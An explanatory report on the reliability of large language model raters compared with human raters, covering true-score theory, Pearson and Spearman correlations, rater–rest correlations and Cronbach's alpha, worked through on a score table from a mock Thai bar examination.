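# Reliability and internal consistency of large language model raters compared with individual human raters

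## What it means for a rater to be reliable

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which raters who independently score the same material give it similar scores. School marks, exam grades and researchers' ratings of interviews all depend on judgement, and competent people often judge the same work differently. In recent years researchers have handed much of this scoring to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that can score an answer using a marking guide. Studies comparing LLMs with human raters often find that the models agree with one another more than people do. Most of the theory needed to interpret this finding was developed by psychologists and exam researchers for human examiners and paper tests.

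A *rater* here is a person or language model that gives each text a score or label. A *panel* is a set of raters who all score the same texts, and their scores fill a *score table* with one row per text and one column per rater. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, calls this arrangement fully crossed. It lets an analyst see whether one rater scores lower than the rest. If each text went to different raters, it would be hard to tell whether a low score came from a weak text or a harsh rater.

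### True scores and random error

The usual starting point is classical test theory, which splits every observed score into two parts:

*X* = *T* + *E*

*X* is the score that the rater gave, *T* is the text's true score, and *E* is the error in that one scoring. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the expected value of the observed scores over replications, which is the average if raters could repeat the scoring endlessly. The word "true" is misleading because this average depends on the scoring procedure and need not match the quality of the text. If every examiner in the pool dislikes long sentences, a good essay written in long sentences has a low true score.

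The theory assumes that errors average out to zero, that they have no correlation with the true scores, and that the error in one scoring has no correlation with the error in another. The variance of the observed scores (their spread across texts, in squared points) is then the sum of two variances:

Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)

Reliability is the share of the total that belongs to the true scores:

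reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*)

Suppose the true scores of a batch of essays have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1. Reliability is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80, so four fifths of the variance in scores reflects stable differences between essays and one fifth is noise. The standard error of measurement, the square root of the error variance, expresses this noise in the units of the mark scheme and is one point here.

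Nobody can observe *T*, so analysts estimate its variance from the covariance between two raters' scores. If the first rater's scores are *T* + *E*₁ and the second's are *T* + *E*₂, their covariance is Var(*T*) plus covariances involving the errors. Under the assumptions, those extra covariances are all zero, so the covariance between the raters equals Var(*T*). If the two raters' scores also have equal variance, the correlation between them equals the reliability of either rater.

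This estimate depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If half of the error variance for the same essays comes from a mistake that both raters make on the same essays in the same direction, the covariance rises to 4.5 and the correlation to 0.90, although the scores contain as much error as before. The calculation counts the shared mistake as a real difference between essays. Lee and Harris accordingly treat rater bias as a threat to validity (whether the scores measure what they should) and note that it rarely enters estimates of reliability.

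Reliability also depends on which texts the raters score. Hallgren describes raters who judge therapists' empathy on a five-point scale, first at a community clinic where the therapists vary a good deal, then at a university clinic where nearly all of them are highly trained and earn a 4 or a 5. Reliability is lower at the university clinic, even though the raters are just as careful, because the therapists differ less in empathy. In the essay example, cutting the true-score variance from 4 to 1 while leaving the error variance unchanged lowers reliability from 0.80 to 0.50. A coefficient for models on one set of essays is therefore not comparable with a coefficient for people on another set, so a fair study has both groups score the same texts.

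### Consistency, absolute agreement and accuracy

Raters can be alike in more than one way. For example, four imaginary raters might score three texts whose quality, by an independent standard, is 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Text | Outside standard | Rater K | Rater L | Rater M | Rater N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

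K and L order and space the texts identically, so their *consistency* is perfect, with a correlation of 1, but their *absolute agreement* is poor because L scores every text two points higher than K does. M and N give identical scores, so both their consistency and their absolute agreement are perfect. But M and N have the worst *accuracy*, which is closeness to the outside standard. They put the middling text last and miss the standard by 2.3 points on average, compared with 2 points for L and none for K. Someone who saw only the four raters' scores, without the standard, would have good reason to prefer M and N.

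In Hallgren's fuller version of the model, a rater's score for a text is the sum of the overall mean, the text's departure from that mean, the rater's own tendency to mark high or low, and a remainder. That tendency, called *severity* (or leniency when the marks are high), counts as error in a coefficient of absolute agreement but not in a coefficient of consistency. The equation has no term for accuracy, so the mistakes that M and N share are included in the text's departure from the mean.

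Whether raters need consistency or absolute agreement depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of how people rate photographs, gives the example of selecting faces by attractiveness. Picking the most and least attractive faces in a set requires raters who order the faces alike, and differences in severity do little harm, but picking every face above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. The paper also warns that Cronbach's alpha, a common coefficient for whole panels, reflects only consistency. Exams with a pass mark need absolute agreement. If the pass mark is 15 out of 30 on three questions, an examiner who marks each question two points low takes six points off every candidate and fails many who would have passed under a colleague.

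### What "several LLM raters" can mean

Lee and Harris insist that no single definition of a replication suits every purpose. The investigator decides which conditions may change from one scoring to the next, and any variation those changes produce counts as error. With human raters, the choice usually seems obvious, since another person scores the text. The choice is less obvious with language models, and a study that reports on "five LLM raters" could have used any of several designs.

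A study may have sent the same text and instructions to one model five times. Models generate text partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same request can return a 6 and then a 7. Repeat runs measure this chance variation and very little else. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that the result should not be called the scorer's reliability, because the wording of the instructions never changes. If every run returns the same scores, the coefficient is 1.000, even if the scores are absurd. The nearest human equivalent is one examiner marking a script again after forgetting the first mark.

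A study may instead keep one model and change the instructions or settings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* does this with 210 responses and three paraphrases of the scoring instruction, holding the marking checklist fixed. It varies the wording because anyone who uses a model as a rater has to settle on one wording, and that choice can affect the scores. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) varies both the model and the prompt (the instructions a model receives). It treats three families of prompt, one of which has the model reason step by step, as a sample from the many that people commonly use. This design can also detect interactions, where a change of wording raises one model's scores and lowers another's.

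A study may instead use different models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has seven models from different providers score the same calls, and divides the variation in scores into differences between calls, systematic differences between models, and a remainder specific to a model and a call. This design comes closest to a panel of human raters, who each have their own training and severity. How independent the models are is still an open question, since models from different providers may make correlated errors.

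Confusing these designs usually makes the models look more reliable than they are. Lee and Harris describe a similar mistake in testing. An investigator wants to know whether results would hold up with other questions on another day, but reports a coefficient from a single sitting. That coefficient is too high because it leaves out error from day-today variation. Comparing the agreement among five runs of one model with the agreement among five different people repeats the mistake. The human figure includes differences in training, taste and severity, while the model's figure includes almost none of the corresponding variation.

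### One person or an average of people

A comparison can also mislead when the human ratings are averages. When raters' errors are independent, averaging *k* raters divides the error variance by *k*. If the true scores and a single rater's errors both have a variance of 1, one rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three has 0.75 and the average of ten has 0.91, even though no individual rater has become more reliable. Comparing one model with the average of ten people, or the average of ten models with one person, therefore largely measures the difference in group size.

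*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertising inside chatbot answers, shows that a model can look much more reliable when compared with individual raters than with groups. The study correlated each of 36 participants' ratings with the mean of the other participants' ratings, and did the same for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 tracked the group mean better than 29 of the 36 individuals, but only about as well as the averaged ratings of two people chosen at random. Larger groups of people did substantially better, while averaging several LLM raters brought only modest gains.

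Comparing an individual model with an individual human rater is also fair because, in much ordinary marking, one person scores each text, and the model would replace that person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes this comparison by estimating the probability that a model's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen human annotator. The correlation between two raters is a suitable measure too, since it expresses the reliability of a single rater. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) points out, it usually overestimates that reliability, because both raters mark the same writing task and the correlation leaves out variation between tasks. Comparing averages is fair when both the model and human scores are averaged, as in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares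 the mean of three models with the mean of three people.

### The Thai bar-exam scores

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) includes a table small enough to work through by hand. The study used a mock version of the Thai bar examination, the national qualifying test for legal practice, held in early 2026. Candidates write long free-form answers, and an examiner gives each answer between 0 and 10 points.

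Fifty candidates answered three questions on partnership and company law. Forty-two were law students and legal practitioners, and eight were language models whose answers the organisers copied into the same kind of booklet. The examiners did not know that any candidate was a machine. Examiner A marked all fifty answers to the first question, Examiner B marked the second question and Examiner C marked the third. For five of the candidates, the other two examiners then also marked each answer without seeing the earlier score, so fifteen answers have three human scores each.

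Claude 4.6 Opus (Anthropic), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) and GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) scored the same fifteen answers. The researchers chose these models before collecting any scores, partly to include three vendors, and later extended the panel to 26 models. Every rater, human or model, worked from the same four documents: the question, the Bar Council's grading regulation, an official answer and the candidate's answer. The regulation defines eight tiers by whether the candidate's conclusion matches the official one and how good the reasoning is. For example, a matching conclusion with very good reasoning earns 9 or 10, and a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4. The rater chooses a tier, then a score within its range in half-point steps. Each model did this in a single pass at temperature 0, without worked examples or access to outside sources.

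| Answer | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
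| 9 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 11 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 13 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Average of the column | 4.67 | 6.33 | 6.30 | 5.93 | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| Standard deviation | 2.90 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.61 | 1.88 | 1.29 |

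The design suits the comparison well because different models and different people rate the same texts, with each rater's scores in a separate column, but three details complicate it. First, the examiners held no trial round to align their marking. Akarajaradwong and colleagues left it out on purpose because a benchmark that relies on one expert's marks usually has no such round either, but studies with trained raters commonly require one, and it might well have brought the examiners' scores closer together. Second, the examiners had written the questions and the official answers, so "identical inputs" refers only to the documents the raters were given, not to what they already knew. Third, Claude 4.6 Opus was both a rater and one of the five candidates, so it scored three of its own answers, and earlier research has found that models tend to favour their own writing.

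The fifteen texts are a small sample, drawn from only five candidates and three questions. The table also has no column of correct scores. The official answer sets out what a candidate should have written but does not specify how many points a partly right answer deserves, so the six columns can be used to calculate consistency and absolute agreement but not accuracy.

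## Correlating raters in pairs

The simplest measure of consistency is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same texts. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, at 0 they have no linear relation, and below 0 one rater tends to score high where the other scores low. The usual version is Pearson's:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

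Here *x* and *y* are the two raters' scores for one text, x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all the texts, and Σ means "add up over the texts". A text adds to the numerator when both raters score it above their own averages or both score it below, and subtracts from it when one scores it above and the other below. The denominator rescales the total by how widely each rater's scores spread.

In the Thai bar-exam table, Examiner A's scores average 4.67 and Examiner B's average 6.33. Three of the fifteen answers show how the numerator of the correlation is summed.

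| Answer | A's score minus A's average | B's score minus B's average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.67 | +0.67 | −2.44 |
| 4 | −4.67 | −2.33 | +10.89 |
| 6 | +4.33 | +2.67 | +11.56 |
| Total for all fifteen | | | +35.67 |

A's squared differences add up to 117.33 and B's to 29.33. The square root of 117.33 × 29.33 is 58.67, so *r* = 35.67/58.67, or 0.61.

The same steps give the other five correlations within the two panels. The Pearson values below are calculated from the published score table, and the Spearman values are the ones Akarajaradwong and colleagues report.

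| Pair | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| B and C | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| **Mean of the examiners** | **0.60** | **0.52** |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| **Mean of the models** | **0.80** | **0.73** |

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Each rater's scores become positions from lowest to highest, with tied answers sharing the average of their positions. Spearman's therefore measures only whether two raters order the answers alike, while Pearson's also depends on how far apart they score them. The models' correlations are about 0.2 higher than the human raters' on either measure, but the choice of measure matters a good deal for Gemini and GPT. Both gave answer 6 their highest score, well above their averages, and that one answer supplies 38%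 of the numerator of their Pearson correlation. In ranks, it is only one place above the next answer and supplies 28%. Ranks also magnify small differences in the crowded middle of the scale. GPT gave answer 11 a 4.5, only half a point below its next-lowest score, but that puts the answer last in GPT's order, while Gemini's 6 puts it in the middle.

Spearman's correlation is the safer choice if a rater's points are not evenly spaced, as may be true of the Bar Council's eight tiers. Pearson's uses more of the information in the scores when the distances between them are meaningful.

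### Averaging the pairs

A panel of *k* raters contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Three raters make 3 pairs, ten make 45, and the study's full panel of 26 models makes 325. Those 325 correlations are much weaker evidence than 325 separate experiments would be, because each model appears in 25 of them. One unusual rater can lower many correlations at once. The values also constrain one another. With Claude and GPT correlated at 0.83 and Gemini and GPT at 0.84, the correlation between Claude and Gemini cannot be below 0.38. In *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, a tutorial on comparing brain activity between people, Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019) warn against running an ordinary *t*-test on pairwise correlations. The test would treat them as independent observations and make the result look more certain than it is.

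The plain mean is the obvious summary of the pairs. The alternative is to convert each correlation to Fisher's *z*, average the *z* values and convert the result back:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

The conversion stretches the upper part of the scale, so that 0.5 becomes 0.55 and 0.8 becomes 1.10. Its purpose is to counter a slight downward bias, since sample correlations have a long tail towards zero. Nastase and colleagues recommend it, but the gain is small. Gorsuch and Lehmann (2010), in *Correlation Coefficients*, simulated 5,000 samples for each of several conditions. With 20 cases per sample and a true correlation of 0.5, the plain mean came out 0.010 too low and the *z* mean 0.012 too high. Strube, in *Averaging Correlation Coefficients*, found that the *z* method copes better when the correlations differ from one another, as the examiners' do. For the bar exam it moves the examiners'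 mean from 0.60 to 0.61 and leaves the models' at 0.80. (Fisher's *z* matters more for confidence intervals.)

Averaging correlations is harder when pairs of raters share different numbers of texts. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality* (2024), one pair of human raters had 80 texts in common and another had 28, so the researchers weighted each correlation by the number of shared texts. A single correlation based on very few shared items is almost meaningless. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports Spearman correlations from 0.20 to 1.00 across 60 pairs of reviewers who typically had four items in common. With four untied items, the correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.80 if two reviewers differ only in the order of two neighbouring items.

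### Finding the rater who differs

A mean of 0.60 could come from three examiners who all agree moderately or from two who agree well and one who does not. The rater–rest correlation, between each rater's scores and the average of everyone else's, helps to tell these cases apart.

The rater–rest correlations, calculated from the published table, compare each rater with the average of the other two. They are 0.55 for examiner A, 0.76 for B and 0.59 for C, and 0.81 for Claude, 0.81 for Gemini and 0.89 for GPT. No model stands apart from the other two. Among the examiners, A has the lowest correlation, but C's is nearly as low even though B and C correlate at 0.75. This is because A's scores spread about twice as widely as B's, so A dominates the average with which C is compared. Putting all three examiners' scores on the same spread before averaging gives 0.56 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.66 for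 C, which makes A the clearer outlier. This adjustment is worth making in a panel of three because each average contains only two raters.

Examiner A gave the first three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. Without those three answers, the mean correlation is 0.82 for both the examiners and the models, so the whole difference between the panels' means comes from A's scores on them.

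That does not show that A was wrong. Akarajaradwong and colleagues trace the dispute to a gap in the grading regulation, which does not settle how to score a correct conclusion that omits a decisive section of the law. Dropping the rater who agrees least with the others would raise the coefficient in any case, because the rater was chosen for that low agreement. *3D surface texture analysis of high‐resolution normal fields for facial skin condition*, which removed the raters with the weakest correlations one by one, acknowledges that each removal raises the apparent correlation but leaves fewer ratings to rely on.

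The same method can compare a model with individual human raters. In *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) studied creativity ratings of uses people suggested for everyday objects. In five datasets with at least three human raters, they correlated each rater's scores, human or model, with the overall total. When scoring the original German, OCSAI, a model trained further on human creativity ratings, was the best rater in two datasets and the weakest in one. CLAUS, another specialised model, was the weakest in four. Saretzki and colleagues note that the total included more human raters than models, which favours the humans.

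Rater–rest correlations should not be compared directly with pairwise ones. Averaging reduces random error, so a rater usually correlates better with the average of the others than with any individual. Nastase and colleagues give an example in which a typical pairwise correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 with the average of a large group. The correlation is higher still if the average includes the rater's own scores. In *This Suits You the Best* (2025), three people who rated summaries on one criterion had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.59, but a mean correlation of 0.83 with an average that included their own scores. If their scores were equally spread, their mean correlation with the average of the other two would be about 0.66.

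Some studies of LLM raters compare the model's correlation with the human average to the correlation between pairs of humans. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a model's correlation with the mean of 16 experts to the average correlation between two experts, which was 0.158, and concludes that the model follows expert opinion more consistently than the experts follow one another. But if all pairs of experts correlated at 0.158, each expert would still correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other fifteen, so the model's correlation would have to exceed 0.34 to be higher than a typical expert's. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) also correlates its three human raters in pairs but correlates the model with their consensus.

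### Changes that leave the correlation untouched

The formula subtracts each rater's own average, so a constant difference in severity, like the two points between Raters K and L, does not affect the correlation. Neither does a difference in spread. Suppose Examiner B had moved every score halfway towards B's own average, so that the 4s became 5.17 and the 9 became 7.67. The top line of the formula would halve from 35.67 to 17.83 and the bottom line from 58.67 to 29.33, so the correlation with A would still be 0.61. But if the pass mark for a single answer were 5, three candidates' answers would fail on the original scores and none would fail on the compressed scores. *(Dis)agreement on Sight-Singing Assessment of Undergraduate Musicians* gives a more extreme example, in which one judge always gives three times the other's mark and the correlation is a perfect 1.

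Gemini's scores are spread almost 50% more widely than GPT's, yet the two models' scores correlate at 0.84, the highest of the six correlations.

### The range of quality in the texts

Like reliability in general, the correlation between two raters rises when the texts differ more in quality. Suppose the two raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, a third of the texts are at each of three quality levels, and only the distance between the levels changes.

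| True scores of the texts | Variance of the true scores | Error variance | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4, 6 and 8 | 2.67 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2, 6 and 10 | 10.67 | 1 | 0.91 |

A researcher who picks texts from every score level, including many very bad and very good ones, will therefore report a higher correlation than one who takes texts as they come, if most of those are middling.

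The bar-exam scores show how strong the effect can be. Removing the four answers that the models scored highest on average cuts the models' mean correlation from 0.80 to 0.36 and the examiners' from 0.60 to 0.37. This eliminates the models' lead, but the comparison is biased against them because their own scores determined which answers were removed. Removing the examiners' top four instead leaves the models at 0.64 and the examiners at 0.29. Each panel's correlation falls further when its own scores determine the removals. All four values are imprecise because only eleven answers remain.

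Two raters can give close scores and still correlate weakly. In the study of managerial decisions, the model and the 16 experts both gave nearly top marks for how actionable the advice was. The model's score was usually within one point of the experts' mean across the study, but the rank correlation on this criterion was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of scores. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* describes the same problem with blood oxygen readings. After exercise, the healthy volunteers' readings on the reference device were all between 96% and 99%, so there was hardly any variation for a second device to track, however accurate it was.

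Correlations can differ between sets of texts for reasons other than range. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found an overall Spearman correlation of 0.40 between a panel of model raters and people's own ratings of 64 supportive conversations. When the researchers divided the conversations into score bands of equal width, the models were more informative about conversations in the upper half of the scale than about low-scoring ones. A narrow range would weaken the correlation in every band, so the difference suggests that the models were worse at telling poor conversations apart.

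All this makes rankings of published correlations hard to interpret. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 correlations between models and medical experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Ten are Pearson correlations and three are Spearman, and they come from different studies with different tasks. The model at 0.94 may be a better rater than the one at 0.40, or the texts it rated may have been easier to tell apart.

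There are statistical corrections for a restricted range. *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence* applies one, Thorndike's case 2, to the test scores of children referred to a clinic. Such a correction requires knowing the spread of scores in the wider population, and it assumes that the relation between the two sets of scores is linear, with the same amount of scatter across the whole range. Few studies of LLM raters could supply the population spread, and the assumption looks doubtful for the supportive conversations.

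## Cronbach's alpha for a panel of raters

A pairwise correlation describes two raters at a time. Anyone who plans to use a panel's total or average score also needs to know how reliable that combined score is, and Cronbach's alpha is the usual estimate. Psychologists mostly apply it to tests, with a row for each person and a column for each question. For a panel, the texts take the place of the people and the raters take the place of the questions:

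alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the raters' variances / variance of the summed scores)

Here *k* is the number of raters. If the raters' scores are uncorrelated, the variance of the summed scores equals the sum of the individual variances and alpha is 0. The more the scores rise and fall together, the larger the variance of the sum and the closer alpha is to 1. Alpha can be negative if the raters' scores tend to move in opposite directions.

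### Where the formula comes from

The variance of the raters' summed scores equals their separate variances plus the covariances between raters, with each pair counted twice, which makes *k*(*k* − 1) covariances for a panel of *k* raters. If the raters' errors are uncorrelated and the raters respond equally strongly to differences between texts, each covariance estimates the variance of the true scores, Var(*T*). Subtracting the separate variances from the variance of the sum and dividing by *k*(*k* − 1) gives the average covariance, which is the best available estimate of Var(*T*).

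Each text's true score is counted *k* times in the sum, so the true part of the summed scores has a variance of *k*² × Var(*T*). The reliability of the sum is this variance divided by the variance of the summed scores, and the formula for alpha is the same fraction rearranged. Dividing every sum by *k* to get an average doesn't change this fraction, so alpha also applies to the panel's average score.

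Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, recall that until the 1950s most researchers estimated a test's reliability by splitting it into halves and correlating them. The result depended on the split, and researchers could not agree on which split was best. Kuder and Richardson had already worked out a formula that required no split for questions marked right or wrong, and others extended it to questions with more than two possible scores. Lee Cronbach's 1951 article named the general version alpha and showed that it equals the average of the estimates from all possible half-splits. *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* notes that this holds only if the halves contain equal numbers of items, so the interpretation does not apply to a panel of three raters.

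### Alpha for the examiners and the models

The Thai bar-exam table gives the following values, all calculated from the published scores.

| | Examiners | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each rater's scores | 8.38 (A), 2.10 (B), 2.21 (C) | 2.60 (Claude), 3.52 (Gemini), 1.67 (GPT) |
| Sum of those variances | 12.68 | 7.79 |
| Variance of the summed scores | 24.71 | 19.75 |
| Average covariance between two raters | 2.00 | 1.99 |
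| **Alpha** | **0.73** | **0.91** |
| Mean pairwise correlation | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Standardised alpha** | **0.82** | **0.92** |

For the examiners, alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 12.68/24.71), or 0.73. For the models it is 3/2 × (1 − 7.79/19.75), or 0.91.

The average covariance is almost the same in both panels, so by this measure the examiners' scores share about as much variance as the models' scores do. The examiners' alpha is lower because their scores also contain more unshared variance, and two thirds of the examiners' total variance comes from Examiner A. Without the three answers that Examiner A marked harshly, alpha on the remaining twelve is 0.90 for the examiners and 0.92 for the models.

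Standardised alpha first puts every rater's scores on the same spread. It needs only the number of raters and *r*, the mean pairwise correlation:

standardised alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With three examiners and a mean correlation of 0.60, this gives 1.79/2.19, or 0.82 (using the unrounded correlation). This is higher than 0.73 because standardising stops Examiner A's widely spread scores from dominating the total. The models' spreads differ less, so standardising barely changes their alpha. The right version depends on how the scores will be used. Ordinary alpha describes the totals an exam board gets by adding up the marks as they stand, while standardised alpha describes the totals it would get if it rescaled each examiner's marks first.

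The α that Akarajaradwong and colleagues report, 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models, is Krippendorff's alpha, not either version of Cronbach's. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, it counts differences in severity as disagreement.

### From the panel to one rater

An alpha of 0.91 belongs to the average of three models. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it into the reliability of a single typical member:

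reliability of one rater = alpha / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × alpha)

The single-rater figure is 0.73/(3 − 1.46) = 0.47 for the examiners and 0.91/(3 − 1.82) = 0.77 for the models. It equals the average covariance divided by the average variance, so less than half of the variance in a typical examiner's marks is shared across the panel, compared with about three quarters for a typical model.

Conversely, if one rater has a reliability of *R*, the same formula gives the average of *m* similar raters a reliability of *mR*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*R*). With a single-examiner reliability of 0.47, it would take about 11 examiners to match the models' 0.91. If every rater's scores are rescaled to the same spread, it would take about eight to match the models' 0.92, so the number of examiners needed depends a good deal on how the analyst treats Examiner A.

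The calculation assumes that the additional examiners resemble the existing ones, which here means that about one in three would mark like A. Dropping A instead raises alpha to 0.86, even with only two raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three examiners as consistent with one another as B and C would reach 0.90, but this figure is optimistic because it leaves out the examiner who differed most. Alpha rises with panel size only when the new raters are about as consistent with the panel as the old ones.

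Alphas from panels of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. Twenty-six raters with a mean correlation of only 0.30 have a standardised alpha of 0.92, the same as the three models with their mean correlation of 0.80. An analyst comparing a panel of ten models with a panel of two people should first convert both alphas to the reliability of one rater, or of the same number of raters.

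### Which other raters the figure describes

*A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* explains that Cronbach interpreted alpha as an estimate of the correlation to expect between two tests whose questions were drawn at random from the same pool. For raters, an alpha of 0.73 suggests that the average of these three examiners' scores would correlate at about 0.73 with the average from three other examiners in the same pool.

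The interpretation is natural for examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council to apply one regulation. For language models, the pool is harder to specify. Claude, Gemini and GPT are all large commercial models, so their alpha may be a better guide to the alpha of three other such models than to that of three small open-weight models. The formula does not identify the pool, so researchers have to justify their choice of pool separately.

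### Equal responses to quality

Alpha equals the reliability of the summed scores only under certain conditions. One of them, called *essential tau-equivalence*, is that all raters' true scores rise by the same amount for a given rise in text quality. Raters can differ in severity and in how much random error they make, but not in how widely they spread their true scores.

Suppose three raters make no errors, and the third spreads the scores three times as widely as the others. If the first two have variances of 1, the third has a variance of 9. The separate variances add to 11, and the summed scores have a variance of 25. Alpha is then 3/2 × (1 − 11/25), or 0.84, although the true reliability is 1. Examiner A's wide spread may lower the examiners' alpha in this way, though random error in A's marks would also widen the spread.

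When essential tau-equivalence fails but the errors are unrelated, alpha underestimates reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt restate the theorem that, in the population, alpha never exceeds the reliability and equals it only under essential tau-equivalence. *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here* (McNeish, 2017) cites a simulation by Green and Yang in which alpha fell as much as 20% short, so that a true reliability of 0.70 would come out in the mid 0.50s. The shortfall is greatest with fewer than about ten items, and most panels have fewer raters than that.

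In the extreme case, the columns measure different things. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding up people's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Each measurement would come out nearly the same if repeated, so the total is highly reliable, but the three are almost uncorrelated, so alpha is close to zero. Alpha would also be low for a panel in which one rater scored legal reasoning, another grammar and a third handwriting, even if each rater's scores were repeatable. A low alpha can therefore come from careful raters who interpret the task differently.

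McNeish adds that the usual calculation treats scores as continuous, and that scales with few categories weaken the covariances and lower alpha. Seven or more categories are generally enough to avoid this. The bar exam is scored from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, which gives 21 possible scores, so this effect matters little there, but it could matter for models that label answers only as good or bad.

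### Unrelated errors

The other main condition is that the raters' errors are uncorrelated. Shared mistakes inflate alpha just as they inflate the correlation between two raters.

The essay example from the start of the report, with a true-score variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, shows the effect for three raters. In the second row, half of each rater's error variance comes from mistakes that all three share.

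| | Alpha | Share of the total's variance that comes from the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Half of the error variance shared | 0.96 | 0.86 |

When raters share errors, averaging no longer cancels them, so the panel's total is less accurate, but alpha is higher. McNeish reports that positive correlations between errors can inflate alpha by as much as 20%. Negative correlations lower alpha but are less common.

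Unequal responses and shared errors can occur in the same panel, so it is not always clear whether alpha overestimates or underestimates reliability. Shared errors matter more when comparing models with people. Models trained on much of the same text plausibly share more errors than people do, and if they do, their lead in alpha is partly an artefact.

### The critics and their opponents

The best-known criticism of alpha is Sijtsma's *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha* (2008), which argued that alpha cannot equal the reliability of a real test under the usual assumptions. His other main objection was that researchers mostly use alpha to measure internal consistency, treating a high value as proof that the questions all measure one thing, when alpha is unrelated to a test's internal structure. He added that statistics from a single administration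 give little information about how accurately the test measures any individual.

The complaint about structure applies to panels too, because panels with different patterns of agreement can have the same alpha. For example, suppose two panels each have six raters whose scores have equal variance. In the first, every pair of raters correlates at 0.30. In the second, the raters form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.60 within each group and 0.10 between groups. Both panels have a mean correlation of 0.30 and therefore an alpha of 0.72. The raters in the second panel seriously disagree about what makes a text good, but only the pairwise correlations show this.

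McNeish criticized alpha on more practical grounds. He reviewed 118 studies that reported internal consistency in three leading psychology journals between January 2014 and October 2016, and found that 92% used alpha alone, despite years of warnings. He recommended that researchers replace alpha with coefficients that make weaker assumptions and usually give higher values.

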